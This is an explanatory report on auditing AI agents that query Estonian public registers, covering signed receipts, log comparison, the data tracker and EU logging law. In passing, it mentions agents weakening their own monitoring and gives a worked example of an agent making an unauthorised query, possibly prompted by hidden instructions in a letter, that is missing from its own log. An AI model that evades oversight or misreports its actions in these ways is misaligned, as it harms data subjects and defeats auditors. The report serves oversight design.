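A gateway records only the queries that pass through it, so the agent should have no other route to a register. The agent should also be unable to change the gateway's settings, because agents have already weakened their own monitoring while carrying out routine tasks. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove which software it is executing, so that an outsider could check that the operator had not replaced that software. They have not built this, and they note that a stolen hardware key could still defeat the protection.

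A gateway that the agent cannot influence is still under its operator's control. The benefits office can reduce this problem by running its own X-Road security server instead of leaving that to the contractor. The server's log would then be independent evidence in a dispute between the office and the contractor. If an applicant accused the office of misusing her data, the office's log would not be independent, and she would need the register's log.

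### Receipts signed on the agent's side

The three drafts below propose standard formats for signed receipts of an agent's actions. They are individual proposals to the IETF, not standards.

*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) describes a receipt that records whether a policy allowed or refused a tool call. A proxy between the agent and the tool usually signs it. According to the draft, an "allow" receipt proves only that the call was permitted. The call may have failed or never run, so proving that it ran requires another receipt afterwards.

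To protect privacy, the draft also forbids including the call's arguments in the receipt. For a register query, this removes the most important detail: the receipt could show that the agent was allowed to use the income service, but not whose income it requested. An optional digest of the request partly makes up for this, but unless the request contains a random value, someone could use the digest to guess the personal code.

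A receipt might state that a third party, such as the tax authority, confirmed the agent's right to the data, but the receipt's signer could have written this itself. Farley therefore lets a reader count the statement as independent only if the third party signed it with its own key and the reader obtained the matching public key elsewhere.

*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) defines a format for producing one signed record per action, which the issuer can register in a transparency log. According to the draft, a receipt does not establish that the recorded inputs were true or complete, that a named person approved this exact action beforehand, or that the action had its intended effect. The draft leaves the comparison of statements from several parties to separate drafts.

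*Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) describes a format in which an agent signs a receipt for a tool call and the caller can sign it too. If the benefits agent signs the income checker's receipt, the two companies running them have agreed on what happened, but the second signature adds little if one contractor runs both agents.

### Receipts signed by the register

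Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service receiving a call should sign the receipt. The protocol, called Sello, would work like this for an income query:

1. The token that authorises the agent also contains the benefits office's public encryption key.
2. The agent presents the token to the tax register, which checks it and answers the query.
3. The register creates a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and digests of the query and the answer.
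4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the office can read it, signs it and publishes it in a log that witnesses also sign.
5. The office finds the receipt by searching for the digest of the token, checks the signatures and decrypts it.

The contractor cannot forge receipts because it lacks the register's signing key, and it cannot read them because it lacks the office's decryption key. It also cannot redirect receipts to itself by replacing the encryption key with its own, because that would invalidate the token's signature.

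X-Road already gives the office a response signed by the register, but keeps it in the archive of the office's security server, whereas Sello puts its receipts in a public log. If the contractor ran that server and deleted the archive, the office would lose the signed responses but could still find the receipts. The receipts contain only digests, so the office would still need a copy of the original answer.

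On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. A receipt was 467 bytes long, and checking 100,000 in a batch would take about 32 seconds. For one night's 3,000 queries, the registers would need less than two seconds of computing time in total and produce 1.4 megabytes of receipts. Figuera used a simulated log on the same machine, so these figures do not include sending receipts over a network. A register could avoid a delay by answering before it publishes the receipt, but a crash between the two steps might lose the receipt.

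Figuera describes several weaknesses:

- An agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts. The office cannot distinguish this from an agent that did nothing.
- A service that colludes with the agent operator can sign false receipts, or sign an old event again as if it were new.
- The log might return ten of twenty matching receipts. All ten would pass every check.
- An owner who loses the decryption key can no longer read any past receipts.
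- Anyone can see which service signed a receipt and the digest of the token.

Figuera's main defence against collusion is to compare receipts from several services. This would help if an agent had booked a flight through an airline and paid through a bank. It helps much less with an income query, because only the tax register takes part. The details visible in the log are also more sensitive for registers than for most services. Anyone reading the log could count the queries a health register had answered under one token and see roughly when it answered them.

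Sello's first version does not guarantee that a search returns everything. To find missing receipts, the office could download the entire log or ask registers to publish in several logs.

The largest obstacle is that no service issues these receipts, and Figuera sees no reason why any would start now. Payment systems could make receipts a condition of payment, or customers could pay more to services that issue them, but neither incentive applies to a tax register. Government can legally require its own registers to issue receipts, although a register holder may resist because the receipts would also document its own mistakes. The office may also have little interest in the evidence if the receipts could reveal that its agent misused data. Figuera therefore suggests encrypting receipts so that a regulator could also read them, without the owner's help, but has not built this.

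### The evidence that a claim needs

The claim "Our agent makes only authorised queries" is too vague to check. Zhao argues that an organisation must specify four things before anyone looks at the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For instance, the benefits office could claim that every query its agent sent to the tax register on the night of 12 March fell within an approved grant naming the person concerned. An auditor would find this claim supported, contradicted or undecidable.

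Zhao sets three conditions for finding such a claim supported. The first is independent coverage, which normally requires someone outside the audited party's control to have recorded every relevant action. The tax register's log can provide this for live queries.

The second is that the authorisation covers the details that matter. If the policy requires approval for each person, a general grant for income queries doesn't satisfy it. In Zhao's worked example, an agent emails a document after a confirmation in its own chat interface, but the authorisation server holds no grant for the email, which contradicts the claim that every email was properly approved.

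Completeness is the third condition, and an auditor must check it separately from integrity. The proof compares two possible nights. On the first, the agent sends two authorised queries, a and b. On the second, it also sends an unauthorised query, c, and omits it from its log. The log is identical on both nights, so any rule based only on this log must give the same verdict for both. That verdict must be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong for the second night and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first. Signatures, hash chains and witnesses do not help because the agent submits the same entries on both nights.

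Contradicting a claim takes less evidence. One query without a grant is enough if the log of grants is complete.

The proofs depend on several assumptions that may fail in practice. One is that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, whereas aider could do either just as easily. The proof that its log cannot support a claim still holds, since a party that can also invent entries is even less trustworthy. To contradict a claim, however, an auditor should count only queries that an independent writer recorded. If the agent's log contains an unauthorised query that the register never received, the query may not have happened.

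Zhao also assumes that independent writers are accurate and outside the audited party's control. A gateway run by the contractor doesn't meet the second condition if the contractor is under investigation. A register can lose entries in a crash, and it isn't independent if its own staff are accused. An organisation can therefore be a suitable witness for some claims but not others.

Another assumption is that an approval recorded for an account came from its holder. If the agent logs in as the caseworker Mari, the authorisation server may record an approval that she never gave. This part of the proof applies only if the agent has its own identity.

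The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and Zhao's worked example uses invented records. Nobody has yet measured how often auditors would reach the right verdict with this method.

### Three queries missing from the agent's log

Suppose the three registers together hold 3,000 entries from the benefits agent's X-Road subsystem for one night, but the agent's own log has 2,997 and passes every cryptographic check.

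Comparing totals is only a start. A difference of three could mean that three entries are missing from the agent's log, or that five are missing and two others have no counterpart in any register. The auditor therefore matches individual entries by their X-Road identifiers, and compares the person and data requested in each pair. In this case all 2,997 entries match, and three appear only in the registers:

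| Entry in a register | Other evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Income of applicant 633, at 02:10:21 | The gateway sent the same request twice, eleven seconds apart, after a timeout | A retry that the agent's software did not log |
| Address of a woman, at 03:42:07 | The request carried the agent's token and a signature from its key, but the complete list of approved people does not include her | A query outside the agent's authority |
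| Property of applicant 871, at 04:15:50 | The register logged no token, and another program also uses the subsystem | Unknown sender |

The signatures prove that someone used the office's X-Road key to send all three queries. The first two queries also show that the agent's log is incomplete. The address query contradicts any claim that all of the agent's queries were authorised, even if the auditor later finds that the other two were.

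The auditor cannot tell from the comparison why the agent requested the address. An applicant's letter may have contained hidden instructions, the agent may have confused two people, or an intruder may have used the agent's key. The entry may be missing from the agent's log because a fault caused the harness to drop it, or because someone removed it before the witnesses signed that part of the log. The auditor could look at the entries just before 03:42 to find out which documents the agent was processing.

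The third query resembles a case in Zhao's example, where a mail gateway recorded four emails and the agent's signed log recorded three. Several people and programs could have used the account, so no one can tell whether the agent sent the fourth email. Reporting the property query as the agent's would be a mistake for the same reason. The office can prevent this in future by giving the agent a subsystem that no other software uses, and the register can log the token.

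An entry may also appear only in the agent's log. The query may have failed before it reached the register, the agent may have used a stored answer, or its software may have recorded a query that was never made. But if the office holds the register's signed response to that query, the register's log is incomplete. Comparing the two logs can therefore expose errors in either one.

If all 3,000 entries had matched, the auditor would know that neither side had left out a query that the other recorded. The match would not rule out queries that the contractor sent under another client's key, or a look-up by an administrator with direct access to the database, because these would be missing from both the agent's log and the registers' entries for the office.

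A script can compare 3,000 entries in seconds, so the office could do this every morning. The registers would need to supply only the identifiers, times and details of the office's own queries. Zhao similarly advises organisations to name a second writer for each type of important action, compare the two records routinely, and keep only the fields that the comparison needs.

### When the data leaves the register

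The register's log shows that the agent obtained an income figure, but not what happens to the figure afterwards. Suppose the agent retrieves a figure of 1,400 euros in March, stores it, and uses it again in June for another application from the same household. The tax register has one entry, from March, but the office has used the figure in two decisions. If the income changed in April, the second decision is based on outdated information, and the register's log would not show this.

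Copies can also lose the information that connects them to a query. Nian and colleagues point out that people and systems routinely copy an agent's output into reports, emails and other software, which often removes the details of how the agent produced it. A caseworker who finds "income: 1,400 euros" in a letter cannot tell whether the figure came from the tax register or the applicant, or whether the model generated it without a source.

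One proposed partial remedy for text is to hide a statistical signal in an agent's choice of words. In tests with four to six agents, this identified the agent behind about 82% to 87% of the text. In a separate test with all the agents' names removed, the figure was only 21% to 24%. Even perfect identification of the agent that wrote the letter would not show which register supplied the income.

A more reliable method is to store each answer with the identifier and time of the original query, and to make the agent cite both whenever it uses the answer. If the agent can read stored answers only through the office's gateway, the gateway can log each use and reject answers older than, say, 24 hours. The agent could still keep a figure in its working text and use it for another case without asking again. Starting each application with an empty working text would limit this. The agent would then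 have to repeat some queries, but each repeat would add an entry to the register's log.

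## Showing citizens who consulted their data

An auditor who compares two logs can find a query that one side failed to record, but may not know whether the query was justified. A woman whose address was requested by a benefits agent for a housing support claim would know at once that the query was unjustified if she had never applied. Estonia's data tracker and similar portals elsewhere let people see the queries made about them.

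### How the data tracker works

The data tracker already lets people see who looked at their entries in registers such as the population register. It has been available on the state portal eesti.ee since 2017 and in the state's mobile app since the end of 2025, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). So far, register holders have joined voluntarily. Tähismaa (2026), in *Andmejälgija muutub kõigile riigiasutustele kohustuslikuks*, counts 22 connected registers out of more than 300 that a planned law would cover.

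The log entries stay with the registers. Sepp, Aas and colleagues (2026), in *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri*, the official memorandum on the planned law, describe what happens when someone opens the tracker:

1. The person signs in to the portal and chooses filters.
2. The portal sends a query with the person's national identity code to the connected registers.
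3. Each register searches its own log for entries about that person.
4. The portal combines the answers in one list.

Retrieving log entries from each register avoids a central database of everyone's dealings with the state. However, the portal can show only what the registers return. If a register holder has deleted an entry or never logged the query, the list looks the same as if the query had never happened.

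According to the Information System Authority's *Data tracker*, each register holder has to build an X-Road service that follows a common protocol to answer the portal's requests. The authority's guidance for register holders, *Soovitusi Andmejälgija rakendamiseks* (2018), describes a filter that reads X-Road messages and copies selected fields into a separate store. A register holder can also write entries directly into the store to show uses of data that did not pass through X-Road.

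In 2023 the justice ministry asked agencies how much work it had been to connect their registers. The answers appear in Logussov's memorandum on bank data, in *Täitemenetluse seadustiku ning tsiviilkohtumenetluse seadustiku ja täitemenetluse seadustiku rakendamise seaduse muutmise seaduse*. The forest register needed 100 hours of development, which cost 6,000 euros. The Tax and Customs Board needed 820 hours, 500 of them from its own staff. Most agencies said the work was neither complicated nor expensive. At these rates, connecting another 300 registers would take between 30,000 and 246,000 hours.

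### What an entry tells the reader

An entry has three main parts: the time, a description of the action, and the person or body that received the data. The description determines whether the entry is any use. RIA's guidance gives good and bad examples, here in translation:

| | Action | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Doctor viewed a prescription, with the prescription number | a doctor, by name |
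| Good | Person's own query about valid driving licences through eesti.ee | the person, by name |
| Bad | PERSONAL DATA BY PERSONAL CODE | INSTITUTION X |
| Bad | EXTENDED PERSON INFO QUERY BY PERSONAL CODE | FOUNDATION Y |

The guidance recommends writing the explanation as a normal sentence of at most 150 characters, without block capitals. A register holder can produce it in three ways. A fixed text is the same for every query to a service, so it works only if all those queries have the same purpose. A variable text takes details from each message, such as the case number in an X-Road header. An official can also type an explanation by hand, but RIA considers this practical only where writing one is already part of the job.

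There is little evidence on how people use the tracker. In 2018 RIA noted that few people used it, and that those who did mostly wanted to know who had processed their data and why. People found queries they had made themselves particularly confusing. For example, someone who checks a driving licence on the portal may later see the query in the tracker and suspect that a stranger made it. RIA also noted that a single query often makes sense only as part of a larger service, since one application can trigger requests to several registers.

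RIA advises register holders to mark automatic queries so that people can distinguish them from look-ups by a particular official. The label "automatic query" would be correct for the benefits agent, but an applicant might conclude that no human had seen her income, although a caseworker reads the agent's findings in the morning. The label also doesn't distinguish a fixed program from an agent that chose the query itself. "An AI agent requested your income, and a caseworker will decide" would give her more information and fit within 150 characters.

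The tracker cannot rely on Estonia's new identity codes for this label. *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (Деловые ведомости, 2026) reports that the government approved the codes in November 2026 to show whether a person or that person's agent has acted. But the first version covers only individuals, who can register one agent each, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). The benefits office could not register its agent, so it would have to name the agent in another field.

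The office should base the description on the purpose in its grant, which is a safer source than the agent's stated reason. The agent's reason may be false, and if the office copied it, the portal would present it to the citizen as an official explanation.

Liisa Pakosta, Estonia's minister of justice and digital affairs, said the tracker had helped identify several cases of misuse and a cyberattack, according to Daily Baltic. Even a few cases would be notable with so few registers connected, but without details it is hard to tell how often a citizen noticed something the agency's own checks had missed.

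### Entries that stay hidden

The requesting organisation may withhold an entry from the person whose data it consulted when a law restricts that person's right to know about it. Possible grounds include national security, criminal investigations, court proceedings and the rights of other people. Without this exception, a suspect could see an investigator's query the next day. The organisation must release the entry when the restriction ends.

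Sepp and colleagues reject a general exemption for registers that contain such entries, because almost any register might have some. They also stress that the organisation restricting the person's rights decides what to withhold, and that the Information System Authority only runs the service.

The tracker cannot show that an entry is hidden, since this alone could alert a suspect, so a person with an empty list cannot know whether it is complete. An organisation could also misuse a restriction to hide its agent's mistake, so an outsider should check why it withheld each entry and whether it released the entry on time.

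### The enforcement register

Estonia's enforcement register connects public bodies with banks. Authorities use it to request account data and to order banks to freeze money. The register is only a channel, so it does not store bank secrets permanently. Under its rules, the details of a request and its answer are kept for 30 days. The requesting agency sends the bank the purpose, the legal basis and a reference to the case, and saves them in its own system. According to Logussov, the bodies responsible for the register have no access to this information.

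Account holders could not see these requests. They had a legal right to ask how an agency had used their data, but they would have had to guess which agency to ask.

The office of Estonia's Chancellor of Justice, who monitors whether laws and authorities respect the constitution, reviewed how the register was used by the Financial Intelligence Unit, which investigates money laundering. The review found that the unit had obtained bank statements of people and companies without an adequate legal basis or the account holder's consent, according to Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026). Ülle Madise, then the Chancellor, argued that bank statements reveal so much about a person that parliament should decide whether an agency may see them. Pakosta suspended the unit's access in summer 2025.

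The data tracker would not necessarily have exposed the problem. An entry such as "bank statement, Financial Intelligence Unit" would have been accurate, and few account holders could judge whether the law allowed the request. But some would probably have asked the unit what legal basis it had, and the unit would have had to answer.

The unit's head, Matis Mäeker, said the unit could do less to help its Finnish counterparts without access. Daily Baltic's *Money Laundering Data Bureau seeks powers back from parliament* (2026) gives the example of fraudsters who take 700,000 euros from a Finnish artists' association and transfer it to an Estonian account. The unit would have to tell Finland that it could not say where the money had gone. Finance minister Jürgen Ligi called the long interruption a disproportionate response to the Chancellor's concerns.

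In September 2025 the government proposed requiring every user of the channel to connect its own system to the data tracker and show its requests there. The resulting rule does not apply to security agencies when they carry out intelligence duties or security clearances. The police and the Internal Security Service had until 1 October 2026 to connect the systems they use for criminal proceedings.

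Both police agencies missed the deadline for connecting to the tracker. On 22 October the justice ministry asked the agency that runs the register to close their access without delay, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register* (2026). The Tax and Customs Board and the bailiffs had connected in time and kept their access. The police had needed only about 245 hours to connect to the tracker for an earlier purpose. Connecting it for criminal cases is probably harder because the software has to withhold each entry until the investigation allows its release.

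Daily Baltic's *Kapo seeks restored access to enforcement register* (2026) reports that Margo Palloson, head of the Internal Security Service, cited the exemption for security work and asked for access to be restored for such work. His agency had made no requests for criminal proceedings since 1 October and had disabled them by technical means.

Parliament approved separate rules for the Financial Intelligence Unit in late October 2026. Under these rules, the unit may request a bank statement only if a specific case requires it and no other source is available. It must log each request and document why it was necessary and lawful, and the Data Protection Inspectorate will regularly review the requests. At the end of October the rules still needed the approval of Estonia's president, Ülle Madise.

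Under these rules, the inspectorate can examine the legal grounds for a request, which an account holder usually cannot do from a short entry. But the account holder may know that a request makes no sense. The same division of work would suit an agent's queries.

### The bill to make the tracker mandatory

On 26 November 2026 the government approved a bill that would require almost all state registers to join the data tracker. The bill was still before parliament in early December. It needs a majority of all members to pass because it also changes laws on court procedure.

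The July 2026 draft, *Avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise ja sellega seonduvalt teiste seaduste muutmise seadus* (2026), contains these main rules:

- Every register connected to X-Road must join, with two exceptions: registers that do not contain Estonian identity codes, and registers created to carry out international agreements.
- The requesting organisation submits the entry to the tracker.
- If a private company receives the data, the register that released it submits the entry.
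- People can see each entry for three years, or for a shorter time if the register's own rules delete its logs sooner.
- The Information System Authority supervises the duty to join.

The first exception exists because the portal searches by identity code, which also means that a foreigner without one cannot use the tracker. The second exists because Estonia cannot oblige another country to report that an investigation has ended, so it might never know when to release an entry. Systems that contain state secrets also fall outside the duty because they do not have to join X-Road.

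It is unclear when the three years begin. In the draft they appear to run from the query, while Sepp and colleagues count them from the entry's publication in the portal. Counting from publication ensures that people can still see entries withheld during a long investigation. If the police look up a suspect's income and the investigation lasts four years, a period that starts with the query will end before the police can release the entry, and the suspect will never see it.

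The July draft made joining mandatory from 1 January 2028, but when the government approved the bill, Pakosta gave the end of 2030 as the final date. Tähismaa writes that most registers might still join within the next year. Ministries will set interim deadlines so that agencies can combine the work with their usual software updates.

According to Tähismaa, the law would eventually give people a complete overview of how all public bodies use their data. But Sepp and colleagues say the tracker is not the only source of this information and does not cover everything.

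### Who submits the entry

At present the register holder builds the service that supplies the entries. The bill would give the main duty to the requesting organisation, which knows why it asked and whether the person may be told. With the enforcement register, the channel lacked this information, so only the agencies could have explained their requests.

The drawback is that an organisation would then report on its own conduct. Suppose the benefits office fills the tracker from its agent's log, and that log is missing the 03:42 query for the woman's address. She would not see the query. If the population register submits the entry instead, she sees the query even though the office never recorded it. A log written by the receiving register helps an auditor in the same way.

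The bill partly allows for this by letting the register that released the data submit its own entry about the same query, provided that the entry describes how the recipient processed the data and the recipient has not restricted the person's right to know. Sepp and colleagues recommend that both sides show their logs, but leave it voluntary to avoid extra work for registers that have no suitable log.

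It would be cheaper for the register to send only the time, recipient and X-Road identifier of each query, and for the requesting organisation to add the explanation. The portal could match the two by identifier. If no explanation arrived, the woman would still see that the office had requested her address, with a note that it had given no reason. Restricted queries would need separate treatment, because a missing explanation would warn a suspect.

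Under the rule on private companies, who submits the entries for an agent could depend on how its contractor connects to X-Road. If the contractor sends queries through the office's connection, the office submits the entries. If the contractor requests and receives the data as a separate X-Road member, the register may have to submit them. Public bodies should agree on who is responsible before an agent starts work, because otherwise each might assume the other is submitting the entries.

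### Look-ups inside a system

An official may open a file in the agency's own database without sending an X-Road query. RmIT's *Arvamuse avaldamine avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seaduse väljatöötamis-kavatsusele* (2025), a response from the finance ministry's IT centre, supports greater transparency but argues that the tracker should cover officials as well as X-Road queries. The July draft defines the tracker's purpose as providing an overview of data exchange, so it does not clearly require agencies to show internal look-ups.

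This leaves out an official at the register holder who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity, because the lookup involves no other agency. It also leaves out much of what an agent does. If the benefits agent reuses a stored income figure months later, the applicant sees only the original query. No new entry appears when the caseworker reads the agent's findings, either.

Adding every internal view would make the list much longer. A caseworker may open the same file ten times in a day, and an agent may read the same document hundreds of times. For ordinary case files, one entry per person per day might be enough, as long as the agency keeps the detailed log for investigators.

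### When routine queries fill the list

Automated checks can make a single unjustified look-up easy to miss in an applicant's list. If an application stays open for 30 nights and the agent sends three queries about it each night, the list grows by 90 entries.

The portal can keep the list short by grouping 90 routine queries into one line that the reader can open to see each one. This is better than leaving automatic queries out of the tracker, which would hide everything the agent did, including the query at 03:42. The July draft has no exception for automatic queries.

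Some automated queries will not appear on anyone's list. If an agent asks how many people in a district receive housing support, the query doesn't identify anyone, so the portal has no identity code to search for.

### Portals in other countries

Other countries have services similar to Estonia's data tracker, which Pakosta calls unique in the world. In Belgium, a person can see which authorities and other bodies consulted or updated their data in the national register during the previous six months. Belgian law excludes the security services and the authorities that investigate crimes. The six-month period is much shorter than Estonia's three years, and someone who checks once a year could miss half of the entries.

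Germany's Online Access Act provides for a "data protection cockpit", a portal where people can see exchanges between public bodies that use their tax identification number. It shows the data exchanged as well as the fact that an exchange took place. An applicant could therefore notice that the tax authority had reported an income of 14,000 euros instead of 1,400, which an Estonian entry such as "income requested" would not reveal. Showing the data also makes the portal a more attractive target for thieves. The law limits this risk by allowing the portal to hold the data only while the person is using it.

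Ukraine uses its Diia app to notify people about requests for their data, so they do not have to remember to check. This suits the woman whose address the agent requested, because she has no reason to check a list of queries about housing support. It would suit an applicant less well if she received three notifications a night for a month. An app could instead notify people immediately when a body with which they have no open case queries their data, and send a weekly summary of all other queries.

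### What EU law entitles a person to know

The Court of Justice of the EU considered access logs in its *Pankki S* judgment (C-579/21) of June 2023. The case concerned an employee of a Finnish bank who was also its customer. He learned in 2014 that other employees had looked up his customer data several times in late 2013. In May 2018, after the bank had dismissed him, he asked who had looked up his data, when, and for what purpose.

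The bank refused to name the employees but explained that it had been investigating a possible conflict of interest. He advised a customer who was the creditor of someone with his surname, and the bank wanted to know whether he was the debtor.

The Court held that Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, entitles a person to learn the dates and purposes of such look-ups. It does not entitle the person to the names of employees who acted under the organisation's authority and followed its instructions, unless the names are essential for exercising the person's rights effectively. Even then, the employees' own rights must be taken into account. Someone who doubts the organisation's explanation can complain to the data protection authority, which can demand further information.

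Estonia can show more than this minimum. The July draft allows the tracker to process the name and identity code of the person who made a query, and RIA's example of a good entry includes the doctor's name.

The judgment did not concern AI agents. The Court protected employees' names because they are personal data, which a program's name normally is not, so an office would find it hard to withhold a name like "income-checker-3" on that ground. But that doesn't give applicants a right to the name. The Court confirmed a right to the dates and purposes of queries, and an office could supply both without disclosing that an agent had made the query.

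The company that runs the agent is easier to classify than the agent itself. The GDPR also gives people a right to know who receives their data, and in *Österreichische Post* (C-154/21), the Court held in 2023 that this normally means the recipients' actual identity. Employees do not count as recipients, but a separate company that obtains an applicant's income data may well count. The applicant could then learn the company's name even if the office did not have to identify its agent.

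The purpose of a query is the most difficult point. The bank could ask its employees why they had looked at the data, and each gave a statement to its internal auditors. If an agent chose a query after reading 40 documents, the office may know only the general purpose it approved in advance. The Court did not have to decide whether "housing support" is a sufficient answer when nobody at the office can explain the specific query. It also did not decide how to treat an agent that followed a stranger's hidden instructions instead of the office's.

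### One night in the tracker

Suppose the benefits agent checks application HS-2026-0412 on the night of 12 March. The applicant later opens the tracker and finds three entries, each with the municipal benefits office as the recipient. The table compares a fixed text with one that the office builds from the query:

| Time | Register | Fixed text | Text built from the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01:13:39 | population | Query of personal data | An AI agent checked who lives at your address for your housing support application |
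| 01:13:49 | tax | Query of personal data | An AI agent requested your total income for your housing support application |
| 01:13:59 | property | Query of personal data | An AI agent checked whether you own a home for your housing support application |

The agent sends a fourth query at 01:14:09, for the income of the applicant's partner. The entry for this query belongs on the partner's list, not the applicant's, because it concerns the partner's data.

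In the first query, the agent asks who lives at an address, so its request may contain no identity code. The applicant's and partner's codes would then appear only in the answer. If the filter reads only requests, neither person will find the entry.

Grouping the night's entries by purpose gives each person a short list. On the same night, the agent also requests the address of the woman who has nothing to do with the application:

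| Reader | Grouped entry | Details after opening it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Your housing support application: 3 queries by an AI agent | household, income and property, 01:13 |
| Partner | Housing support application in your household: 2 queries by an AI agent | household at 01:13, income at 01:14 |
| Unrelated woman | Housing support: 1 query by an AI agent, no application in your name | address at 03:42 |

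After 30 nights, the applicant would still see one line, now showing 90 queries. The portal should start a new line if the agent requests a different kind of data, such as health records, or queries a register for the first time. Otherwise, the new kind of access would only raise the count on a line she had learned to ignore.

The woman's entry needs the words "no application in your name". Its purpose and recipient match those of thousands of legitimate entries, so without these words she might assume that the municipality was updating its files. The benefits office can add them automatically by comparing her identity code with its list of applicants and their households. The same comparison would alert the office, so it could investigate before she complained.

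The entry should omit the case number, which could help her identify the person whose application the agent was processing. A separate reference number would let her ask the office about the query, and the office could use it to find the agent, the grant and the documents the agent had read before 03:42.

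## Legal duties to log, and the privacy of the logs

People who use Estonia's data tracker can see a look-up of their data only if someone recorded it and has not yet deleted the record. EU law explicitly requires police forces to log each consultation of personal data. For most other public bodies, a similar duty follows only indirectly from general rules on security and accountability. The AI Act will add a duty to log what high-risk AI systems do. None of these rules expressly requires a tamper-evident log, and the logs are personal data that the same laws protect.

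### Logging by the police

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), known as the Law Enforcement Directive, covers the police and other authorities when they prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Article 25 requires them to log at least the collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure, combination and erasure of data in automated systems. For consultations and disclosures, the log must make it possible to establish the date, time and justification, who received the data and, "as far as possible", who consulted or disclosed it.

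The benefits office does not investigate crime, so the directive does not cover its agent. The directive would cover a police agent that searched the same three registers for a suspect's address, income and property. The police would have to log each consultation and the step in which the agent combined the answers. That step takes place in the police's own system, where no register holder can see it.

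The directive's preamble suggests that a reader of the log may be able to infer the justification from the identity of the person who consulted the data. This is plausible for a detective assigned to one case, but not for an agent working on hundreds of cases at once. For an agent, the police would have to record the case, and preferably the officer who set the task, with every query.

The police may use the logs only to check whether processing was lawful, to monitor themselves, to protect the data's integrity and security, and in criminal proceedings. They could search the logs for unusual queries by an agent, but would struggle to justify using them to train a new agent. Member states could give systems set up before 6 May 2016 more time to comply with the logging rule, until 6 May 2026 at the latest.

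Article 25 does not mention tamper evidence. Article 29 requires authorities to take measures, based on a risk evaluation, to prevent unauthorised changes to stored personal data, which includes log entries. Strict access controls might satisfy this rule, but someone reading the log later still could not tell whether an administrator with access had changed an entry.

### What the GDPR implies

The GDPR has no article on access logs. Article 30 requires a record of processing activities, but the record describes categories of processing, not individual queries. One entry, such as "income data from the tax authority for housing support", could cover all the income queries that the benefits agent sends in a year.

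The case for logging each query depends on other articles of the GDPR. An organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR's principles, and its security must be appropriate to the risk. After a data breach, it normally has 72 hours to notify the authority and should, where possible, say roughly how many people the breach affects. An office that doesn't know whose data its agent retrieved cannot reliably estimate that number. An office also needs some record of past look-ups to give people the dates and purposes that the *Pankki S* judgment entitles them to.

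The European Court of Human Rights ruled on an inadequate log in *I v. Finland* (2008), before the GDPR existed. A nurse with HIV suspected that colleagues had read her patient file at the hospital where she worked. The hospital's system showed only the five most recent consultations, and deleted those once the file returned to the archive. She could not prove her suspicion, and the Court found that Finland had failed to protect her private life. If a tax register kept only the last five look-ups, an agent that checked the same applicant every night would displace the record of an improper look-up within five nights.

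The benefits office decides why and how the agent uses applicants' data, which makes it the "controller" under the GDPR. The contractor is normally its "processor", and their contract must require the contractor to give the office the information needed to demonstrate compliance. The office can therefore demand the contractor's logs. The tax authority is a separate controller and must decide for itself what to log.

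The GDPR does not specify which fields such logs must contain or how long they must be kept. A data protection authority could decide that the risk of misuse makes tamper-evident logs appropriate for a health register, but the regulation leaves this to case-by-case assessment.

### Is the benefits agent a high-risk system?

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III or because it is part of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, such as a medical device. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, Annex III covers eight areas, including essential services and law enforcement.

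The essential services category in Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance. The Act's preamble gives housing assistance as an example. The benefits agent therefore appears to qualify, even though a caseworker makes the final decision. Cuatrecasas reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, classification is based on a system's intended purpose, and human involvement does not rule out a high-risk classification.

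Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. An agent that copied one income figure into each file might qualify, but one that compares income, household and property and then writes findings has more influence on the decision. The exemption also does not cover profiling, which includes automated evaluation of a person's economic situation.

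The contractor would make this assessment itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, requires a provider that relies on the exemption to document its reasoning before it releases the system, and still to register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the assessment. If they accept it, the high-risk logging rules do not apply.

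### Who has to keep the agent's logs

The AI Act divides the main duties between a system's provider and its deployer. It defines a deployer as the body that uses a system under its own authority, so the benefits office is the deployer even if the contractor runs the agent on the contractor's computers. Surapani and colleagues instead treat the deployer and the operator as the same party, the organisation that configures the agent and supplies its credentials.

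The contractor is the provider if it sells the agent under its own name. But the definition of a provider reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* also includes a public authority that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. A municipality that commissions an agent and brands it as its own could therefore have the duties of both a provider and a deployer.

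Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a database. Those logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. No such list covers the benefits agent, so the Act does not expressly require its log to show which register it queried.

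Deployers must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024), Springlex's copy of the article, gives the same minimum for providers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can set a different period. A subcontractor that runs the income checker may be neither the provider nor the deployer of the benefits agent, so its contract should give the office access to the subcontractor's logs.

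The six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short for a benefits appeal. The bank customer in *Pankki S* asked in 2018 about look-ups from 2013, and a log kept for only six months would have been deleted years earlier.

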